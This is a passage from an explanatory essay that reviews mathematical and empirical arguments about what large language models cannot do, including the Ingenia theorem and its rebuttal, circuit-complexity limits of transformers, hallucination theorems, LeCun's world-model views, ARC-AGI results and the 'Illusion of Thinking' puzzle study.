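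Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, which is hard to believe of LLMs. Suppose a person might continue a sentence with any of 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of 50,000. A random choice would be human-like 0.2% of the time, and a modern LLM does far better. They would answer that people who find an AI human-like haven't tested it critically enough. Stricter tests have often exposed weaknesses in AI systems, but a system can have many weaknesses and still beat 0.2%. This example suggests that something is wrong with the step from the mathematics to real AI. It doesn't refute the mathematics itself, because the theorem concerns what happens as situations get longer.

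### Whose behaviour is it?

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) traces the problem with the proof to its data. The examples in the description of Ingenia's task come from people, but the proof allows them to come from any source, as long as a computer can generate them efficiently. An appendix to the original article requires the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution".

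Human behaviour is one particular source of data, and it has a lot of structure. People's chess moves reflect the rules of chess, and their writing rarely contains strings of letters that break every rule of grammar. A learning method could exploit such patterns to do well on human data, yet fail on the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof doesn't rule out such a method, because the method would be useless in the first step of the reduction, just as the machine that squares only small numbers was useless for 13 × 24.

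Ingenia's problem can be defined in two ways, and neither gives the claimed result. If the learning method has to work for every efficiently generated source, the proof holds. But as Guerzhoy points out, "AI-by-Learning" is then a misleading name for the general problem of learning from examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but too hard to learn. If the method has to work only for human behaviour, the name is accurate, but nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to the problem, which the proof requires.

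The same flaw would let one prove false claims. One could replace "situation" with "photograph" and "human-like behaviour" with "correct label" throughout the proof without changing its reasoning. It would then follow that learning to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is intractable, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to do it in 2012. A defender could object that success on one collection doesn't show how the difficulty grows with larger ones, so Guerzhoy adds a much easier task, deciding whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is plainly learnable for pictures of any size, yet by the same proof it would be intractable.

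### Easy cases of a hard problem

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one people could make about SAT, the best-known NP-hard problem. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together. A typical condition is "a, or b, or not c", where each letter stands for a true or false statement. No known method is fast on every list.

If each condition mentions only two letters, the problem is called 2-SAT, and it is easy. Suppose the conditions are "a or b", "not a, or b" and "not b, or c". If b were false, the first condition would require a to be true and the second would require it to be false. So b must be true, and the third condition then makes c true. With two letters per condition, ruling out one option always forces the other, so a program can follow the consequences of a guess until it reaches a contradiction or no further values are forced. With three letters,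 ruling out one option still leaves a choice between the other two, so the number of combinations to try can multiply.

The Ingenia Theorem shows that for any fast learning method there is some source of data on which it fails, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is such a source. Similarly, a proof that SAT is hard in general doesn't show that a given SAT problem is hard, since every 2-SAT problem is also a SAT problem and can be solved quickly.

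This also undermines the claim that Ingenia's task is a lower bound on the real one. Van Rooij and colleagues made the task easier by supplying perfect data and asking for very little, but they also made it harder by demanding a method that works on every source. The proof does not show that the resulting task is easier overall than the real one.

### Could somebody repair the proof?

Guerzhoy thinks a repair is conceivable, but sees obstacles. One is that a theorem about human behaviour needs an exact mathematical description of that behaviour, which nobody has. It might be enough to prove that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary. He says such a proof would be very interesting, but the article doesn't contain one. Data sources known to be unlearnable tend to involve things like cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it. No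 one has shown that human behaviour naturally produces data like this.

A defender could instead try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable, but would also have to show that this part matters. People can follow algorithms, for instance, and perhaps some of these are scrambling algorithms. But people can't do much of this in their heads, so they use pen and paper. Learning becomes easier if their written working is in the data, and the problem may become artificial if it isn't. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key as long as the message, but other people can't predict them either, so this failure wouldn't count against an AGI. Perhaps, too, people follow only algorithms that are close to ones already available as computer code, which could also be in the training data.

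The remaining obstacle is that every learning method has built-in assumptions, which researchers call its inductive bias. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, a bias can still suit one particular problem very well. For example, the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet were built to detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, which helps because a cat can appear in any part of it. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find the right bias for AGI, but nobody has proved that they can't.

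A child learns a language and much other human behaviour from a limited number of examples, with the help of whatever evolution built into the brain. If thought is computation, as the proof assumes, then at least one fast method can learn human behaviour. A critic can fairly reply that children also have bodies and act on the world, so they learn from more than examples of what people do. Engineers may have no practical way to copy what children start with, but that is a different problem from the one in the theorem.

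Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. He hasn't shown that the structure of human behaviour makes it learnable with acceptable resources, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. They are right, but a forecaster who thinks AGI is likely doesn't need such a proof.

A version of the rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, according to the references of *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026). That paper sorts objections to LLMs by the kind of limit they assert, and finds that many amount to the claim that human-level language is computable but can't be learned from a realistic amount of data. Its clearest example is the Ingenia Theorem, which Guerzhoy credits with being precise enough that others could find the flaw.

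He also argues from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP. The argument counts somewhat against the view that *no* physical process could produce intelligence with feasible resources, although, like Chalmers's argument from evolution, it is weaker if Earth was lucky. It counts less against the theorem itself, because evolution never had to match a set of examples, so its success doesn't show that Ingenia's task is tractable.

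### What the theorem would leave open

Even if somebody repaired the proof, it would show only that human behaviour cannot be learned from examples. Ingenia can use any method, but has only examples of what people did in various situations. Other approaches to AGI would use different information. Whole-brain emulation would use maps and recordings of a brain, and the systems that Sutton favours would use the results of their own actions. Somebody might also write a program by hand from a good theory of the mind. Van Rooij and colleagues make the broader claim that cognition "cannot plausibly be (re)made through engineering", but they would need another argument to rule out these approaches.

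The theorem is also about being human-like, which isn't quite what the working definition of AGI requires. The best chess programs often win with moves that no person would consider. A system that handled every task that way would still be an AGI, but it would score badly on Ingenia's test, which counts only behaviours that people might show.

As for AGI in principle, the proof assumes that some computational process generates human behaviour, which Lucas, Penrose, and Landgrebe and Smith deny. Van Rooij and colleagues infer from this assumption that an algorithm for human behaviour exists. They want to keep computationalism, the idea that cognition is computation, because it helps psychologists to state theories exactly and to discard some of them. If a theory says that people solve a certain problem, and the problem turns out to be intractable, then people can't be solving it in general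 and the theory needs revising.

They reject "makeism", their word for the belief that building a mind is possible and would be enough to explain it. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guest and van Rooij similarly complain that AI has a history of mistaking artefacts for theories of cognition, or even for minds. A news item from Radboud University, where both work, illustrates the point with tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone understood what causes tides. This is a reasonable warning to psychologists who treat LLMs as models of the mind, but it doesn't count against AGI, because a machine could do any mental task a person can without explaining how people do it.

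## What do the mathematical limits of language models rule out?

Van Rooij and colleagues meant their theorem to cover every way of learning from data. Other researchers have proved limits for language models in particular. Each of these proofs applies to a precisely defined system, such as a transformer that answers in a single pass, and a small change to the system can remove the limit.

It also matters which of these questions a theorem answers:

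- **Expression:** do any parameters exist that would make the network do the task?
- **Learning:** would training find such parameters?
- **Behaviour:** does a particular trained model do the task?

If no setting of a model's parameters would let it do a task, training can't teach it to, which is why a single threshold unit can't learn XOR. But even when suitable parameters exist, as the universal approximation theorem guarantees in some cases, training may never find them.

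### One pass through the network

A transformer that answers immediately has only as many steps of computation as it has layers, however long the question is. To work out the consequences, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, compared a transformer with a circuit made of threshold gates. These gates resemble Rosenblatt's units, and each one checks whether enough of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) explains that depth corresponds to the running time on an ideal computer that does as much as possible in parallel.

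A problem is in the class TC⁰ if threshold circuits can solve it with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows only polynomially. Multiplying two long numbers and sorting a list are in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only TC⁰ problems in one pass, if the precision of its internal numbers is limited to a number of bits proportional to log n for an input of n tokens. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small, fixed-depth circuit, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth.

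The result depends on the precision. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report that if the number of digits stays fixed as the input grows, the transformer falls into a smaller class, AC⁰. Circuits in that class can't even determine whether a long string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros. Unlimited precision could make transformers much more powerful, but researchers generally consider it unrealistic.

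Tracking a series of swaps is a problem that might lie outside TC⁰. In one version, five cups in a row hold balls A, B, C, D and E. Somebody calls out the swaps, and the task is to give the final order of the balls.

| Cups swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (Start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| 1 and 5 | A E D C B |
| 2 and 3 | A D E C B |

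Doing 1,000 swaps one at a time takes 1,000 steps. A parallel computer can be much faster because any two successive swaps amount to a single rearrangement, so it can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. But longer series still need more rounds, and a transformer has the same number of layers however long the input is.

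In the 1980s David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which contains TC⁰. If a one-pass transformer could track the swaps for a series of any length, the two classes would be the same. Most computer scientists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it, so a circuit of fixed depth might still be able to track five cups. A fixed depth is enough for four.

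Merrill and Sabharwal's other examples depend on similar assumptions. One is deciding whether a given grammar can generate a given string. A one-pass transformer can't do this for every grammar and string unless TC⁰ contains every problem in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Kolaitis and Sengupta say it is still an open question whether it does.

These limits also apply only to inputs that are long enough. The smallest GPT-2 takes in about a thousand tokens, so its input can never contain more than about a thousand swaps. Its 12 layers might be enough to track those swaps if each layer did one of the 10 rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that real transformers may solve such problems easily when the input is short.

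The limit is probably not unique to transformers either. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture that is equally easy to run in parallel will have a similar limit. Parallel computation makes it practical to train very large models, so a rival architecture might have to give up some of that advantage to escape the limit.

### Writing down the intermediate steps

Merrill and Sabharwal note that their result doesn't cover a model that reads its own output, as chatbots do all the time. In the swap example, a model can write down the new order after every swap. To get from B A C D E to B E C D A, it needs only the previous order and the next swap. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, which makes just 1,200 cases, and a fixed number of layers can handle that many. The network stays the same, but it runs more times when the series is longer.

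A year later, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved how much this helps in general. The last row of the table comes from other work that Kolaitis and Sengupta describe.

| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
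| About n | Anything a finite automaton can, but nothing that takes much more than n² steps on a Turing machine |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can |

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one to another as it reads its input. The five cups are an example, with 120 states.

The row for P means that chain of thought removes the limit for every problem that ordinary software can solve in polynomial time. Like ordinary software, a language model with chain of thought still can't solve problems outside P in polynomial time.

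The proof that transformers can do this much depends on several idealisations, such as precision that grows with the length of the text and attention that averages over some positions and completely ignores the others. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with softmax attention, which real models use, can also imitate any Turing machine if their chain of thought has no length limit.

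A polynomial number of tokens can still be very large. If a problem takes n³ tokens and n is 10,000, the model has to write a trillion tokens, which takes more than 300 years at 100 tokens a second. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large transformer so many times would probably be impractical.

They also prove only that suitable parameters exist. Finding them can be much harder, as the parity problem from *Perceptrons* shows. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer by hand that determines in one pass whether a string contains an odd number of ones. But researchers mostly failed when they tried to train transformers from examples to do this on longer strings.

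Written steps can also help with learning. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki (2024) studied a harder version of parity, in which only some of the digits count and the learner has to discover which. They proved that a small transformer learns this quickly if its training includes the intermediate results, but very slowly if its training includes only questions and answers. This fits Guerzhoy's point that human behaviour may be easier to learn when the data includes people's written working. Nobody has a comparable theory for a whole LLM. Kolaitis and Sengupta say a central challenge is to connect results about what models can express with what trained models do.

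### A released model as a universal computer

One theorem does concern a particular trained model. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) proved that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro can run any computer program without any change to its parameters.

Schuurmans and colleagues began with a universal Turing machine that has only 15 states and two symbols. They translated it into a Lag system, a simple kind of computer from the 1960s that works on one long string of symbols. At each step, their system looks at the first two symbols, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string according to one of 2,027 rules, and deletes the first symbol. They put the rules into a prompt and tested Gemini on each one, and it gave the right output every time. Every computation by the Lag system is a sequence of these steps, so Gemini can carry out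 any computation the system can.

This requires another program to store the string, which can grow without limit, and show the model two symbols at a time. The model must always choose its most probable token, so that the same input always produces the same output. The method is also extremely slow. When the string is 100 symbols long, one step to the right by the Turing machine takes 980,400 calls to Gemini.

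Only 16 of the 2,027 rules add two symbols to the string, but the result depends on them. If every rule added exactly one symbol, the string could never grow, and Schuurmans and colleagues prove that such a system isn't universal.

Universality is a modest achievement, though. Schuurmans and colleagues show that a "4-gram" model, which is little more than a table of short sequences, can be universal in the same way, and nobody would call that table intelligent. They also conjecture that almost any LLM is universal before any training. Their theorem is a good answer to the claim that some algorithms are impossible for an LLM, whatever help it gets with memory. But somebody still has to supply the algorithm, and the theorem doesn't show that Gemini could find the right one for a new problem.

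### LeCun's formula for accumulating errors

In talks since 2023, LeCun has argued that models that write one token at a time are bound to fail on long answers. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, the probability is 37% after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000.

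The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token, and never corrected. In practice the risk is uneven, because the preceding text almost completely determines many tokens, such as the second half of a long word. If only 20 of the 1,000 tokens involve a real choice, and each of those has a 1% risk of error, the answer is correct 82% of the time.

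Errors may also come in clusters. Suppose a model misunderstands one question in ten and gets 10% of the tokens wrong in those answers, but makes no mistakes in the others. It still gets 1% of tokens wrong on average, yet 90% of its answers are correct, however long they are.

The assumption about correction matters most. Suppose a model that has gone wrong has a probability c of getting back on course at each token. If p_n is the probability that it is on course after n tokens, then

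p_(n+1) = (1 − e) p_n + c (1 − p_n)

In the long run, p_n settles at c / (c + e). The table uses e = 0.01 and c = 0.1.

| Tokens | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% |

LeCun's argument applies again if some errors can't be undone, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file. If the error rate is 1% per token and one error in 100 can't be undone, the risk of an irreversible error is 0.0001 per token. The chance of avoiding all such errors is about 90% over 1,000 tokens but only 0.005% over 100,000. The formula also fits the swap example well, because one wrong order usually makes every later one wrong. A model that gets 0.1% of the orders wrong will track 1,000 swaps correctly only 37% of the time unless it checks its work.

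The formula would apply equally to a person who did a long calculation and never checked it. Writing one token at a time doesn't cause errors by itself. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that the probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A model that had learned these probabilities perfectly from error-free documents could therefore write token by token with e = 0. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that a real transformer, with limited computation, may start a sentence it can't finish truthfully.

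So the formula doesn't show that LLMs must fail at long tasks. Whether they fail depends on how small e is and how often they detect their mistakes, and researchers have to measure both.

### A proof that covers every computer program

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model produces. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims to prove that nobody can eliminate hallucination from LLMs. The paper defines hallucination as any failure to match a "ground truth" function f, which gives the one correct answer to every question.

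The proof uses diagonalisation. It starts with a list of all the models in some family and a list of all possible questions. It then defines f to answer the first question differently from the first model, the second question differently from the second model, and so on. In this example, every answer is a number, and f adds 1 to each number on the diagonal.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
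|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 2 | **3** |
| Correct answer, f | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. Each stage of a model's training counts as a separate model on the list, so more training doesn't prevent this. If f is defined so that its answer to the nth question differs from the answers of the first n models, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

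The proof assumes only that an LLM is a computer program that always produces an output, so it applies equally to a chess program, a pocket calculator and any AI system LeCun builds. It resembles the earlier argument that no program can predict every computable sequence. If human answers are computable, the proof also applies to people. Since people have general intelligence, being right about every computable function then can't be a requirement for AGI.

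Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable in the real world because their formal world is part of the real one. But they constructed f, the function that defines the correct answers, to disagree with the models, and the theorem doesn't show that anyone would ever want to know the answers to the questions f answers. They also accept that the theorem no longer applies if a model gets information about f from a source other than training examples, such as a database.

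Infinitely many errors can also be a tiny share of the answers people ask for. A calculator that failed on every number with more than a million digits would fail on infinitely many inputs, but hardly any user would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, which holds for any architecture, algorithm or training data, but argues that the errors can be rare enough not to matter.

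### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala do estimate how often a model will hallucinate, but for a much narrower case. Their theorem is about arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule, such as what a particular woman ate for lunch last Tuesday. It also assumes the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that it gives each kind of statement as much probability as that kind has in real text.

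An old statistical rule, the Good-Turing estimate, predicts how many of the facts in future text will be new. If 20% of the facts in a large sample appear exactly once, about 20% of the next facts will be ones that the sample didn't contain. A calibrated model must therefore produce unseen statements about 20% of the time. But it can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all the plausible ones are false. Apart from some terms that are usually small, Kalai and Vempala's result is

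hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration

The limit doesn't depend on the transformer architecture. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Developers can reduce it with further training, but this makes the model less well calibrated. There is also no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known articles, or about facts that follow a rule, such as sums.

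How well the formula predicts actual rates is less clear. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) treats the relationship as qualitative because its strength varied greatly between models and datasets in the experiments.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their proof uses a language model to test whether a statement is valid. A statement passes if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They show that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice the test's error rate, minus some correction terms. If nobody could tell valid statements from invalid ones, as with birthdays that aren't in the training data, a model that imitates its training text well will make errors. This proof also doesn't depend on the model being a transformer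 or predicting the next word.

In one example, researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. No machine or person could work out the date from text that doesn't contain it, but a person would normally admit to not knowing. A model could also admit this. A model that always said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be useless.

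Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, blame the way developers test models for much of the guessing that remains after further training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know" would. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and a model would score highest by guessing only when it was more than 50% sure.

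## How have predictions about what LLMs cannot do fared?

Theorems leave most practical questions about language models open, but experiments can test many of the critics' predictions. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, because he thought no text explains it. ChatGPT, released that November, could answer the question.

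LeCun may have picked a bad example. His general argument, that text contains too little about the physical world, doesn't depend on it.

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun likes to compare amounts of data. According to The Next Web, he puts all the text on the internet at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which a person would need about 400,000 years to read, and says that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision alone. The child's side of the sum is

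16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes a second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The hours come to 11 a day for four years. The figure of 2 million bytes a second comes from assuming that each of the roughly 2 million fibres in the two optic nerves carries one byte a second. The 20 trillion tokens, at four or five bytes each, come to 0.8 to 1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, so the arithmetic is right.

The rate per fibre is a reasonable guess. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated, from recordings of guinea-pig eyes, that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 million bytes a second from two eyes. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) gives another version of LeCun's calculation, with ten bytes per fibre and a smaller collection of text. In that version the child takes in 50 times as much data as the text contains.

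A more serious problem is that bytes don't measure how much there is to learn. By this count, a baby who stares at a ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes, as many as in a billion words of text. LeCun's reply, as Le summarises it, is that this kind of learning needs redundancy. A system that learns by predicting one part of its data from another can learn only if the parts are related. In the technical sense, random static carries as much information as a signal can, but it teaches nothing. That is a good reply, but it also means that we can't settle the question by counting bytes.

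People born blind receive none of these bytes, yet they have general intelligence. LeCun could answer that they learn about objects by touching them and moving around. His argument would then be about acting in the world, and an LLM that only reads text would still fall short.

Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* compares words instead. It estimates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would have heard about 105 million by the age of four, a figure it calls ludicrously high. A typical LLM is trained on 20 trillion tokens, or about 15 trillion words, which is more than 140,000 times as many. LLMs are clearly very inefficient learners of language, which counts heavily against them on Chollet's definition. On a definition based on performance, this matters only if the training text runs out.

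Developers now train many leading models on images, and some on video, so the objection that models learn only from text no longer applies to them. LeCun responds that the problem is how these models represent images. He says that turning images into tokens and mixing them with text loses most of what matters about the physical world.

### World models and AMI Labs

LeCun thinks a machine needs a world model. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported, he defined it as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action:

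next state = f(current state, action)

A robot with a good f can plan by running f on several possible sequences of actions and carrying out the one with the best predicted result. If f predicts that pushing a cup 5 centimetres leaves it on the table and pushing it 10 centimetres sends it over the edge, the robot can choose the shorter push without first trying either one.

The obvious way to learn f is to predict the next frame of a video, as an LLM predicts the next token. But an LLM can give every token in its vocabulary a probability, whereas even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible versions. Suppose the network instead predicts one brightness for each pixel, and training penalises the squared error. A ball is equally likely to roll left or right, so a certain pixel on the left will be 1 or 0 with equal probability. The expected penalty for predicting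 p is

½(1 − p)² + ½p²

This is smallest at p = ½, so the network draws a half-bright ball on both sides. LeCun calls such results blurry averages. His diagnosis applies to this training method, but other methods avoid the blur, and commercial video generators produce sharp pictures.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder E turns each frame into a shorter list of numbers, and a predictor P tries to predict the next list from the current one. Training reduces the error

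‖P(E(current frame)) − E(next frame)‖²

The encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the path of every droplet when a bottle smashes. But the error would also be zero if the encoder produced the same list for every frame, so engineers have to build a safeguard.

The best published evidence for JEPA comes from LeCun's years at Meta. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, showed a model called V-JEPA pairs of videos, one of which was physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. On one test, the model's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs. The multimodal LLMs they tested did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A successor, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan robot arm movements in laboratories it had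 no data from, and Meta reported that the arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts.

AMI Labs, which LeCun founded to develop world models, has shown much less. The Next Web reports his claim that its video models can already detect impossible events on screen, as V-JEPA did at Meta. This isn't evidence that a JEPA can hold a conversation or prove a theorem. V-JEPA is also a transformer, so LeCun disagrees with the LLM companies mostly about data and training rather than architecture in the strict sense.

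He also points out that there are no fully self-driving cars or domestic robots, and no machine that can match a house cat. Driverless taxis now work in some cities, but otherwise he is right. However, no kind of AI, including his own, has achieved these things yet, so their absence is weak evidence that LLMs in particular are the problem.

### Chollet and the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet made the more precise prediction that an LLM would do well on tasks that resemble something in its training data, and badly when it has to work out a new method on the spot. He reasoned that an LLM stores a huge number of patterns from that data and recombines them. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, by Afifi-Sabet, describes a 2024 podcast in which Chollet called LLMs a dead end for AGI for this reason. He also said they had delayed AGI by up to ten years by drawing money away from other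 ideas.

His ARC-AGI tests are meant to check this. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few coloured grids, each before and after a change. The solver has to find the rule, such as "shapes with a hole turn red", and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. The third version consists of the small games described earlier, which come without instructions.

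| Test | When | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o, with no training in written reasoning | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, trained to reason in writing | 76% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best model | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Best model | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | Best model | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
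| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

Chollet was largely right about plain text-trained models. He pointed out in 2025 that making them some 50,000 times larger had raised their scores on the first test only from 0% to about 10%. He didn't expect the other systems to improve so quickly. A 2026 blog post, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, but that gap had nearly closed a few months later.

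ARC Prize admits that it also made a wrong prediction. Before launching the third test, it expected that a model might finish a game but would need far more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. Astra, with the harness that preserves its reasoning, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize now says that once a leading model "understands" a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

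This is hard to describe as recombining stored patterns, unless that phrase also covers what people do in a new game. With the standard harness, Astra invented its own shorthand to keep track of positions, rules and plans. One note read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". When it could run code, it wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened in the game. Predicting the next state from the current one and an action is what LeCun asks of a world model, although a game on a grid is much simpler than a kitchen.

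A defender of Chollet's original view can still point to his formula, which divides by a system's prior knowledge as well as its experience. Astra needed few moves in each game, but it had already been through a vast amount of training, and the score doesn't show how much of that training resembled the games. This makes the comparison with people uncertain, but Astra's result still means something because people also bring a lot of prior knowledge to a new game.

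Chollet now expects AGI sooner than he did, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which quotes him as saying that progress is twice as fast as he had predicted.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's results a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but it doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike much of ordinary life, ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same position always has the same result. ARC Prize had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it didn't adopt this position in response to Astra's results.

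In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also finds the model impressive. He has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, so he takes Astra's notes as "*extraordinarily* vindicating". But he says nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks. He suspects Astra performs best where a computer can verify the answer.

That suspicion is reasonable because reinforcement learning needs a grader, and games, proofs and programs are much easier to grade than advice. Independent results at Astra's launch were also uneven. The Next Web's article on the two harnesses reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as the model it replaced. Astra was better at long office tasks but worse at scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. Its ARC-AGI-3 results alone would have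 suggested a large improvement everywhere.

### Puzzles and "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, attracted more attention than any of these results when it appeared in June 2025. The researchers used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time to find where models began to fail.

One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of discs on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for 3 discs, 1,023 for 10 and 32,767 for 15.

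Shojaee and colleagues compared models that write out their reasoning with similar models that don't. On easy puzzles the plain models did as well or better, and on harder ones the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain difficulty both kinds failed completely. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles approached that difficulty, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

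Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and listed the model Claude Opus as its first author. He later said it had started partly as a joke, and it contained mistakes, but two of its objections are sound. The first is that the models had to list every move. At about ten tokens a move, a solution for 15 discs takes about 330,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked models to write a program that solves the puzzle, they did. The second is that a river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for not finding one.

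Neither objection explains all the failures. Listing the moves for a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes only about 10,000 tokens, and the models failed at about that size. One model that could reliably solve the five-disc version, which takes 31 moves, failed a river crossing with three pairs, which has a solution in 11. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common online and those to larger river crossings are rarer, which gives some support to Chollet's idea of stored patterns.

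A small, constant error rate could explain the sudden collapse. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 0.5% of its moves and never corrects one. By the formula for accumulating errors, it would solve 86% of five-disc puzzles, 53% of seven-disc puzzles and 0.6% of ten-disc puzzles. The drop is steep because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small, cheap LLM to solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which took over a million moves, without an error. A program asked the LLM for one move at a time, reminded it of the strategy, and took repeated votes until one answer was far enough ahead. The collapse was real, but a program built around an LLM could avoid it. Whether the LLM itself solved the puzzle is debatable, since people had supplied the strategy and the program kept track of the discs.

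### Tests that count wrong answers as right, and the reverse

The impossible river crossings are one example of a common problem. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming ability, has 500 real problems from software projects. A model writes a fix, and automatic checks that the model doesn't see test whether it works.

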